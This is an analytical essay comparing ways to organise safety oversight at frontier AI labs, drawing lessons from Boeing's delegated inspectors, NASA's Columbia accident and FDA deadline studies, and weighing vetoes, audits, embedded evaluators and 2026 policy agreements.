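Unit members also answer to both Boeing and the FAA. In 2016, while Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about a third of them said in an internal review that they were concerned about interference, according to Stars and Stripes. Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure* (2020) reports that the FAA proposed the fine in August 2020, alleging that at least four managers had put undue pressure on unit members at Boeing's South Carolina factory or interfered with their work. Boeing said it would not tolerate such pressure.

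One person can be given two conflicting duties. Kucera, an engineer, told Senate Commerce Committee investigators that he had to test engines for the FAA and also prepare the same engines to pass. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed".

The 737 MAX shows what can go wrong, although pressure on unit members is only part of the story. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a new piece of flight-control software, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes several instances in which Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA failed to give it important information about the plane. The inspector general's auditors concluded that Boeing's process and structure "do not ensure ODA personnel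 are adequately independent", as Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* quotes them. (ODA stands for Organization Designation Authorization, the name of the delegation scheme.)

However, the same audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. According to HSToday, it also found that limitations in the FAA's guidance and procedures contributed to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. The FAA was independent of Boeing and could have refused to certify the plane, but it didn't understand the software well enough to see why it should. Unit members were close enough to the work to learn about problems, but they were less free to report them. More distant reviewers would have been freer to report problems but less likely to learn about them.

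Boeing later changed how it manages the unit members. The Air Current reports that in February 2024 an expert panel, set up under a law passed after the crashes, credited the new structure with reducing opportunities for interference. But according to AVweb, unit members still feared retaliation for speaking up, and the panel thought this fear affected how well they did their jobs. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA accepted them all, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

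The Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (October 2024) reported that the FAA still had trouble dealing with allegations of undue pressure. The continued allegations show that changing the managers wasn't enough to settle the matter, but the new structure hasn't necessarily failed, since people may report more pressure once they have a safer way to do so.

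None of these investigations compared Boeing's planes with similar planes that FAA staff certified alone. Like the press reports about AI launches, they contain little about the faults that insiders quietly fixed. The findings are good evidence that embedded checkers come under pressure, but they can't show whether embedding them makes aircraft more or less safe overall.

Safety staff inside an AI lab's research group face a similar conflict with less outside support. A unit member at Boeing acts for a public authority, and the company may be fined if managers interfere. The FAA can also take back the powers it delegates. According to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee, it stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for 737 MAX and 787 aircraft because of production problems. The agency later agreed to set measurable conditions for returning delegated powers,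 with a deadline of September 2025. A safety engineer at a lab usually acts only for the lab. If a third of Boeing's unit members worried about interference despite their legal position, a lab that embeds its safety staff should at least survey them about interference, anonymously and more than once.

### The safety staff who said nothing about Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without destroying one, and NASA had come to accept these strikes.

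The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) blamed the loss of the shuttle on NASA's organisation as well as the foam strike. NASA had safety staff at several levels whose stated mission was to provide checks and balances. They attended the meetings during the flight at which engineers and managers discussed the foam strike, but they took little part, and the board wrote in its chapter on organisational causes that their silence had "undermined oversight". Worried engineers therefore had no separate channel for their concerns.

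The board traced much of this to the safety organisation's dependence on the shuttle programme, which funded it. The organisation couldn't carry out detailed analyses of its own. To question the programme's view of the foam, its staff would have needed data and engineers that the programme controlled. Even without threats, staff with no analysis of their own had little to add to what the programme's engineers had already said.

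Managers also reversed the burden of proof. Engineers who wanted pictures of the damaged wing had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA's normal rule was to show that it was safe. OpenAI's testers faced the same burden with the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended moving some decisions out of the shuttle programme. An independent technical authority would be responsible for all technical requirements and for any waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. Before the Columbia accident, the people responsible for keeping the shuttle on schedule could also waive its requirements. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, in Warwick's report for FlightGlobal. The board also wanted NASA's central safety office to have its own funding and direct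 authority over safety staff throughout the shuttle programme.

NASA created an independent engineering capacity, changed how its mission managers worked and flew again in July 2005. A separate task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before that flight, according to BTW Media. During the flight, a large piece of foam came off another part of the tank. It caused no disaster, but NASA suspended flights again to redesign the area. Even with a more independent authority, NASA still didn't fully understand how the foam behaved.

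The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia, until 2011, without losing another crew. That sounds like success, but it is weak evidence. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, or about 1.8% of them. If the risk had stayed exactly the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 67%:

(1 − 2/113)^22 ≈ 0.67

NASA also redesigned the tank and inspected the shuttle in orbit, so even a real improvement might owe little to the new authority.

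The board's explanation of the accident is also open to doubt. It studied one organisation after a disaster, and hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Budget cuts are another possible cause. Warwick reports that NASA cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s. An independent safety office with too few people might also have missed the danger. The board treated culture, budgets and structure as connected, and doubted that renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

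Still, the board's account is relevant to where labs should place safety teams. A central team that has to ask the research group for model access, computing power and help running each test could have a veto and rarely find grounds to use it. Labs also have a close equivalent to the authority over waivers. When a model narrowly misses a safety threshold, somebody decides whether to release it anyway, and at several labs that person is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

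### Drug approvals close to a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is independent of drug companies and can refuse to approve a drug. In 1992 Congress gave it deadlines. Drug companies agreed to pay fees, and in return the FDA promised to decide on 90% of applications within 12 months (later 10), or within six months for priority drugs, which treat serious conditions or improve on existing treatments. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

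In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times, to see whether it made worse decisions when time was running out. Of the drugs approved just before a deadline, 14% later turned out to have severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the others. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or received a black-box warning, the FDA's strongest safety label.

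The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that he and his co-authors had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records had also missed many. In his corrected figures, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The rate for near-deadline drugs was now three times the rate for the others, down from nearly five times. These percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so small errors matter. If four of the 13 had been mistakes, the near-deadline rate would have dropped from 15% to 10%.

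*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with more data. It first showed that the deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. Once the agency had a six-month deadline for priority drugs, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such peak before the deadlines. When Congress moved the deadline for ordinary drugs from 12 months to 10, the peak moved too, which is hard to explain by the drugs themselves.

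They then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after approval. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times other drugs' odds of receiving a new black-box warning. If 5% of other drugs received one, about 15% of the near-deadline drugs would. Their odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were nearly seven times as high, but this figure is less certain because withdrawals are rare. Carpenter and colleagues suspect the harm arises in the last stage of a review, when the FDA settles the warnings on the label and the plan for managing risks. A hurried reviewer may approve a drug that deserved approval but leave out a warning that doctors needed.

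FDA staff disputed this too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli said Carpenter's team had made data errors and omitted obvious factors that could explain the result. When they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. A separate study of 219 drugs, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), found no connection between the timing of a review and later warnings or withdrawals. Priority drugs were about 3.5 times as likely to get a new black-box warning, but the FDA accepts more risk in drugs for serious diseases (Mezher, *FDA Officials*, 2017). The FDA team concluded that reviewers might not have been able to avoid these problems with the information they had.

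Both sides had a stake in the answer, so a study by other researchers is useful. Downing, Shah and colleagues followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third had a new safety problem after approval. Treatments approved near a deadline had such problems at 1.9 times the rate of others, with a wide plausible range of 1.2 to 3 times. katheride reproduces the study's summary in *Hot Topics*, a medical library's blog.

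| Study | Treatments | Problems counted | Did near-deadline approvals do worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, as corrected | 314 | Black-box warnings, withdrawals | Yes, 15% against 5% |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 | Also safety alerts and discontinued forms of a drug | Yes, except for discontinued forms |
| Schick, Miller and colleagues | 219 | Black-box warnings, withdrawals | No |
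| Downing and colleagues | 222 | Also FDA safety communications | Yes, 1.9 times the rate |

Differences between the studies could explain some of their disagreement. Downing and colleagues included biological treatments and counted milder problems, which gave them more events to analyse. Schick, Miller and colleagues left out both. A deadline effect seems more likely than not, but its size is uncertain. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often.

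Downing and colleagues also found that treatments approved in under 200 days had less than half as many later problems as other treatments. This suggests that a short review isn't dangerous in itself, though it doesn't show that quick reviews are safer, since easy cases probably finish early. The danger more likely comes from reaching a deadline while reviewers still have unanswered questions.

Reviewers may rush even without a formal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) studied drug approvals in the US, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6% of approvals, about two and a half times the average for the other months. Approvals also rose at month-end and just before national holidays. They rose before the Lunar New Year in Asia, but not elsewhere. Drugs approved at these times had more reports of serious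 side effects, including deaths.

Cohen and colleagues think regulators were rushing to finish pending reviews in December. The drugs approved that month were no newer or more complicated than the others. They estimate that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but the figure is rough because reports of side effects are incomplete and depend partly on how many people take a drug. They also couldn't count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner, so they can't say whether the rush did more harm than good.

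The drug studies suggest that formal independence doesn't protect reviewers from deadline pressure. They don't test where to put a safety team, because the FDA stayed outside the drug companies throughout. However, its funding wasn't wholly independent. By 2008, company fees paid for about half of the $680 million it planned to spend on reviewing new drugs, and it risked losing tens of millions of dollars if it missed its targets. Missed deadlines were also visible sooner than missed dangers, which might take years to appear.

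A lab's reviewers face the same imbalance on a much shorter schedule. The FDA had at least six months for each drug, while OpenAI's testers had a week for GPT-4o. Labs set most of their own launch dates, so they have more freedom than the FDA to move a launch when questions remain. Cohen and colleagues propose spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or holding some drugs approved in busy periods for a second review before the final go-ahead. The second idea would suit a lab that releases several models within a few weeks, provided someone has the authority to hold them.

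## Which designs are proposed for frontier labs, and who could stop a release under each?

Under most of the designs proposed for frontier labs, the chief executive would still decide whether to release a model. A central safety team with a veto could stop a launch by itself, but only if the chief executive can't replace the team's head. The other designs mainly change who hears about a fault, how early, and whom they can tell. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, adds checking teams, outside auditors and board committees but gives none of them the power to stop a release. European and Californian rules on internal responsibility also leave the launch decision with the company.

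Labs and other companies already use versions of the first three designs below. Researchers and lab leaders have proposed the others in writing. A lab could combine several of these designs.

### Full integration with research

In this design, safety staff work in the research organisation and report to its head, who also controls their budget and pay. OpenAI moved close to this design in July 2026, when it put its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety. Safety staff in this position see training results as they arrive and can ask for a change while it is still easy to make. The head of research decides how much power they have over a release.

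When the head of research also runs safety, critics worry that one person has to deliver both progress and caution. If that person delays a model by a month, the whole company notices the delay, but nobody sees the harm it prevented. Defenders can reply that a head of research with no responsibility for safety will treat it as another department's problem. That reply is good for everyday choices, such as how much computing power to spend on a test, but weaker for launch disputes, because people outside the research group may never hear about them. OpenAI reduces this risk by sending test results to its Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from several parts of the company.

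### A second reporting line outside product

In this design, safety specialists sit with the developers but have two managers. The head of the product group directs their daily work, while a safety manager outside the group hires them and sets their pay. A specialist who thinks a launch is unsafe can tell the safety manager in an ordinary conversation, without having to make a complaint.

The design's strength depends on what the outside manager controls. Microsoft's divisional security chiefs have only a route to senior leadership. Safety engineers at Alder, the fictional lab, had that route as well as protected pay and the power to hold a release.

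Many of the Boeing employees who acted for the regulator worried about interference, which is the obvious argument against having safety staff report to two bosses. But Boeing paid those employees and decided their promotions, and having an outside manager make those decisions would remove the most direct form of pressure. A lab could also move specialists between product groups every year or two to keep them from adopting their colleagues' views, though with each move it would lose some of the product knowledge that embedding is supposed to provide.

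### A central team with a veto

A central team with a veto tests models itself, and the company cannot release a model until the head of the team approves it. To use the veto well, the team needs its own budget, computing power and access to models. NASA's safety staff lacked such independent resources before the Columbia accident.

The veto also has to work in practice. Microsoft was supposed to wait for clearance from its joint safety board with OpenAI, but it was able to put GPT-4 online in India without that clearance. A lab could prevent this by building the approval into its release software, so that nobody can deploy a model until the safety team has signed off. It would also need to limit the chief executive's power to dismiss the head of safety, since a chief executive who can do so freely may be able to get around a veto by appointing someone else. Requiring the lab's board to approve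 the dismissal would make that harder.

People with a veto may also use it too often, because they get the blame if a model they approved does serious harm, but nobody can prove that a model they blocked would have been harmless. If a lab makes 40 safe releases a year and the team wrongly blocks 5% of them for two weeks each, the two delays total four weeks, and a competitor may release a model in that time.

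A lab can limit this drawback by restricting the veto to severe harms and setting a time limit on each hold. For example, a hold might lapse after 14 days unless the board renews it. The safety team would then have to convince the board to extend the hold, but would not have to do so before the planned launch date.

### Three lines of defence

Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, has proposed that AI developers adopt the three lines model used by banks. In a lab, the researchers and product managers who build a model would form the first line, a safety or risk team the second, and internal auditors the third.

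For example, developers might test whether a model gives dangerous biological advice. The safety team would decide whether the test was hard enough. Months later, the auditors might pick ten past releases and check whether anyone had repeated the test after the last change to each model.

This division of duties doesn't determine who approves a launch. A lab could set up all three lines and still let the same executive decide. Banks that appointed a risk officer only because the law required one didn't become measurably safer, which is good reason to doubt that labelling teams would help. The three lines are more useful for identifying a missing function. Frontier labs have many people who build models and a fair number who test them, but few of the published safety frameworks provide for anyone to audit the process.

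### Internal audit

Schuett also argued early on that internal audit could cover risks that model tests miss. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out four practical choices for doing this: what the auditors examine, who employs them, how often they audit, and what they can access.

Gomez and colleagues divide the possible subjects into three levels and rate each one:

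| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous abilities, filters, refusals | Quickly | High | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, protection of weights, response to incidents | At a medium rate | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Release gates, routes for raising concerns, overrides, board oversight | Slowly | Low | Low |

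Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but users keep finding new ways around its safeguards, and filters offer no protection if someone steals the weights. Auditing all three levels is the most reliable option and the most expensive.

Governance audits are the cheapest option and the most useful for finding out whether safety advice has any effect. Auditors could list every release in the past year that a reviewer objected to, then check who overruled the objection and whether that person had the authority to. Outsiders have no such list for any frontier lab.

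The second choice is whether to employ the auditors, hire an outside firm, or do both. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in doing both, with an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. The company can then show its most sensitive material to employees and only part of it to the outsiders, whose involvement makes the audit more credible. Outsourcing the whole audit makes it more independent but exposes more of the company's secrets.

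Labs could be audited every year, every six months, every three months or continuously, or reviewed quickly when something happens. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model appears roughly every 110 days. At that rate, an annual audit would fall about three releases behind. At OpenAI's recent average of nine and a half weeks between flagship models, it would fall five or six behind. An annual check may be enough for rules about who can override whom, because they change slowly, but monitoring logs need checking much more often.

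Auditors' access can range from organisation charts and policies, through internal reports and interviews, to logs, code and models. Auditors who see more can find more, but each extra person with access increases the risk of a leak. To reduce that risk, a lab could give auditors different levels of access, make them work in a sealed environment, or let their access expire. An audit of overrides would need launch records and interviews but not the model's weights.

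Gomez and colleagues report several difficulties that Schuett foresaw. Audits could slow down a company that releases models quickly, few auditors understand the technology, and independence is hard to preserve in a company run by its founders. Auditors also can't stop a launch, because they have to stay out of the decisions they audit, but they can affect later launches. For example, if a board learned from an audit that executives had overruled the safety team six times in a year, twice without writing down why, it would have grounds to change the rules.

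### Outside evaluators who work inside the lab

Outside evaluators have usually had a few days or weeks with a model before its release. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders ongoing access comparable to an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods and finished models. Amodei compared these outsiders to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

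Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for other companies. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. The six team members work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment and with its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

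Those two rules are compatible, since Anthropic could cut a description of its training methods and leave in a conclusion that the risk is high. Readers would then know what METR thinks but might not be able to check its reasoning, depending on how much Anthropic cuts.

The consulting company Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models too. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, but even without shares, Accenture has an interest in keeping a partnership of that size. Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

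*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

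Anthropic says embedded evaluators make its claims easier to verify, which they can do without the power to give orders. It doesn't present them as a substitute for its own responsibility. Anthropic could still end METR's access, though it would presumably have to explain why. A law that took that choice away from the company would be a better safeguard. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. Such a law would make the evaluators harder to remove, but the role Amodei described in September was to verify, report and assess, not to approve launches.

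### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. (Super Intelligence is the administration's term for AI.) As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

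1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that problems get fixed;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

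None of the four layers includes a power to stop a release. The closest is the second, under which companies should "empower an internal team" to make sure the controls work and "any issues are remediated", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A safety team could argue that it can't do this without holding some launches, but a chief executive could answer that fixing a problem next month also counts as remediation.

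The second layer also combines two jobs, getting problems fixed and judging the fixes. A team can't independently judge fixes it was responsible for getting made, so under the accord the outside auditor would judge them.

The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised its "self-policing". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and use the firmer word "will" only when promising to meet regularly and set standards.

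The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the six companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
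| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors, as a committee, to check its compliance |

None of the five deadlines had passed when Stan wrote on 6 December, and all of them are voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". There is no deadline for the auditors' findings. A company could hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check.

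Martin's main objection is that the accord does not change the companies' commercial incentives. Shifting money from better models to safety makes business sense only if safety spending earns as much. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could satisfy the accord with an audit of one narrow set of controls.

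Others are more positive. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the commitment as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a step forward, though it leaves questions open. Amodei, who signed it, called it "a start", and the text leaves room for later laws. That may be its main value, because Congress could more easily give powers to existing auditors and board committees than create new ones.

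### European and Californian rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more force than the accord. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must send the EU's AI Office a framework that explains how they manage severe risks. Gomez and colleagues explain that under Commitment 8, which covers internal responsibility, a company must decide and record who assesses its handling of these risks, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The company can assign the assessment to employees or outsiders.

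The code's 2025 text also describes an arrangement, much like the three lines model, that will count as sufficient. A board committee or similar independent body oversees the risks, and the heads of research and product are responsible for managing them. An executive with no responsibility for research or product development supports and monitors this work. Someone such as a head of internal audit provides assurance. A lab with a single vice-president for research and safety would need another executive to do the monitoring, or would have to meet the commitment some other way. The code doesn't give the monitoring executive a veto.

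California's law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they handle risks from models they use only internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

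SB 53 requires a company to follow its own written framework. If the framework lets the chief executive overrule the safety team, doing so doesn't break it. A company that promises its safety team a veto therefore takes on a legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer framework avoids. The $1 million fine is also small. Martin cites a report that Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, so the fine was less than two hours' revenue.

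The US government's power to stop a release is less clearly defined. A June 2026 order lets companies voluntarily give national security agencies early access to their models for 30 days, but the government can't use this arrangement to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Yet that same month, OpenAI waited for government sign-off before releasing GPT-5.6 widely. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) called the administration's framework a de facto licensing system and noted that the government had not published it.

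### What the companies' own frameworks promise

In a project at the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

Independent oversight was especially weak. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that point because it describes its Responsible Scaling Officer in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. Stelling and colleagues often couldn't tell from a company's framework who makes the final decision or whether anyone has a veto.

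Low scores for governance are harder to excuse than low scores for predicting new dangers, because companies can copy governance practices from other industries or from one another. A company that matched the best score on every governance criterion would reach 75%, while the median score is 20%. For analysing and evaluating risks, the corresponding figures are 39% and 17%.

The scores measure written commitments, not behaviour, so a company with a strong safety team but a vague document will score badly, and one that ignores its detailed document will score well. The scoring also involved judgment, and SaferAI chose the standard.

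Anthropic and OpenAI have revised or added to their frameworks since then, so the 2025 scores are partly out of date. If the six signatories of the White House Accord meet their deadlines and write the new teams into their frameworks, their oversight scores should rise, even if nobody gains the power to stop a release.

### A serious finding five days before launch

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on a Monday. On the Wednesday before, a safety tester finds that a series of innocent-looking questions gets the model to give dangerous laboratory advice in six of 100 attempts. Engineers can add a filter by Saturday. The head of product wants to add it and launch on time, but the tester thinks it will take two weeks to find out whether the filter works.

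| Design | Who learns of it | Who decides about Monday | If the tester still objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full integration | The head of research, probably the same day | The head of research or the chief executive | No other manager has to hear the objection |
| Second reporting line | The head of product and the outside safety manager | The chief executive, or a board committee if staff can appeal to it | The safety manager takes the case higher |
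| Central team with a veto | The central team, if it has its own access | The central team | The launch waits unless someone can overrule or replace the team's head |
| Three lines | The developers and the safety team | Usually the chief executive | The safety team can go to the board; auditors review the case later |
| Internal audit | Auditors, usually after the launch | Whoever decided before | Auditors record whether the decision followed the rules |
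| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders, possibly the same day | The company | The evaluators can publish their view, usually later |
| White House Accord | The internal team, then the auditor and board committee | The company | The board committee receives a report |

Under most of these designs, the launch goes ahead if nobody makes a decision in time. The outside safety manager might need Thursday to study the finding, and the chief executive might need Friday. If the board committee then needs three days' notice, it meets on the day of the launch, too late for the tester to use their right of appeal.

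A lab could fix this without moving any staff by making a serious objection automatically hold the launch until the next person in the chain rules on it. The head of product, who would otherwise benefit from a slow appeal, would then want a quick one. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms during training works similarly.

Some objections raised under an automatic-hold rule would be weak. To reduce these, the lab could require a second safety specialist to confirm each finding and limit the rule to harms its framework already lists as severe. That limit would have excluded the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which testers only felt was slightly off.

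The tester and the head of product may also find a compromise. They could launch on Monday with all questions on the dangerous subject blocked, give the model only to a few trusted customers, or release an earlier version that has passed its tests. Each option is less disruptive than a two-week delay. Staff who know the product well are more likely to think of these options, which favours both embedded designs. But the head of product has more reason to accept a compromise if somebody can hold the launch.

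Embedded evaluators would do little to change the outcome on Monday, because their report would probably come out after the launch. They might still affect the decision, because a chief executive who knows that METR has seen the finding has to expect a public account of it and may prefer to wait two weeks. This only works if the company can't have the finding removed from the report as sensitive, and a company could reasonably ask METR to remove details of how to get dangerous laboratory advice.

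If the tester finds the fault eight weeks before launch, the engineers have time to build the filter, test it for two weeks and still release the model on the planned date. The tester doesn't need a veto, because fixing the fault doesn't delay the release. Full integration, the weakest design in the five-day case, may be the best here, because it gives the tester the best chance of finding the fault that early.
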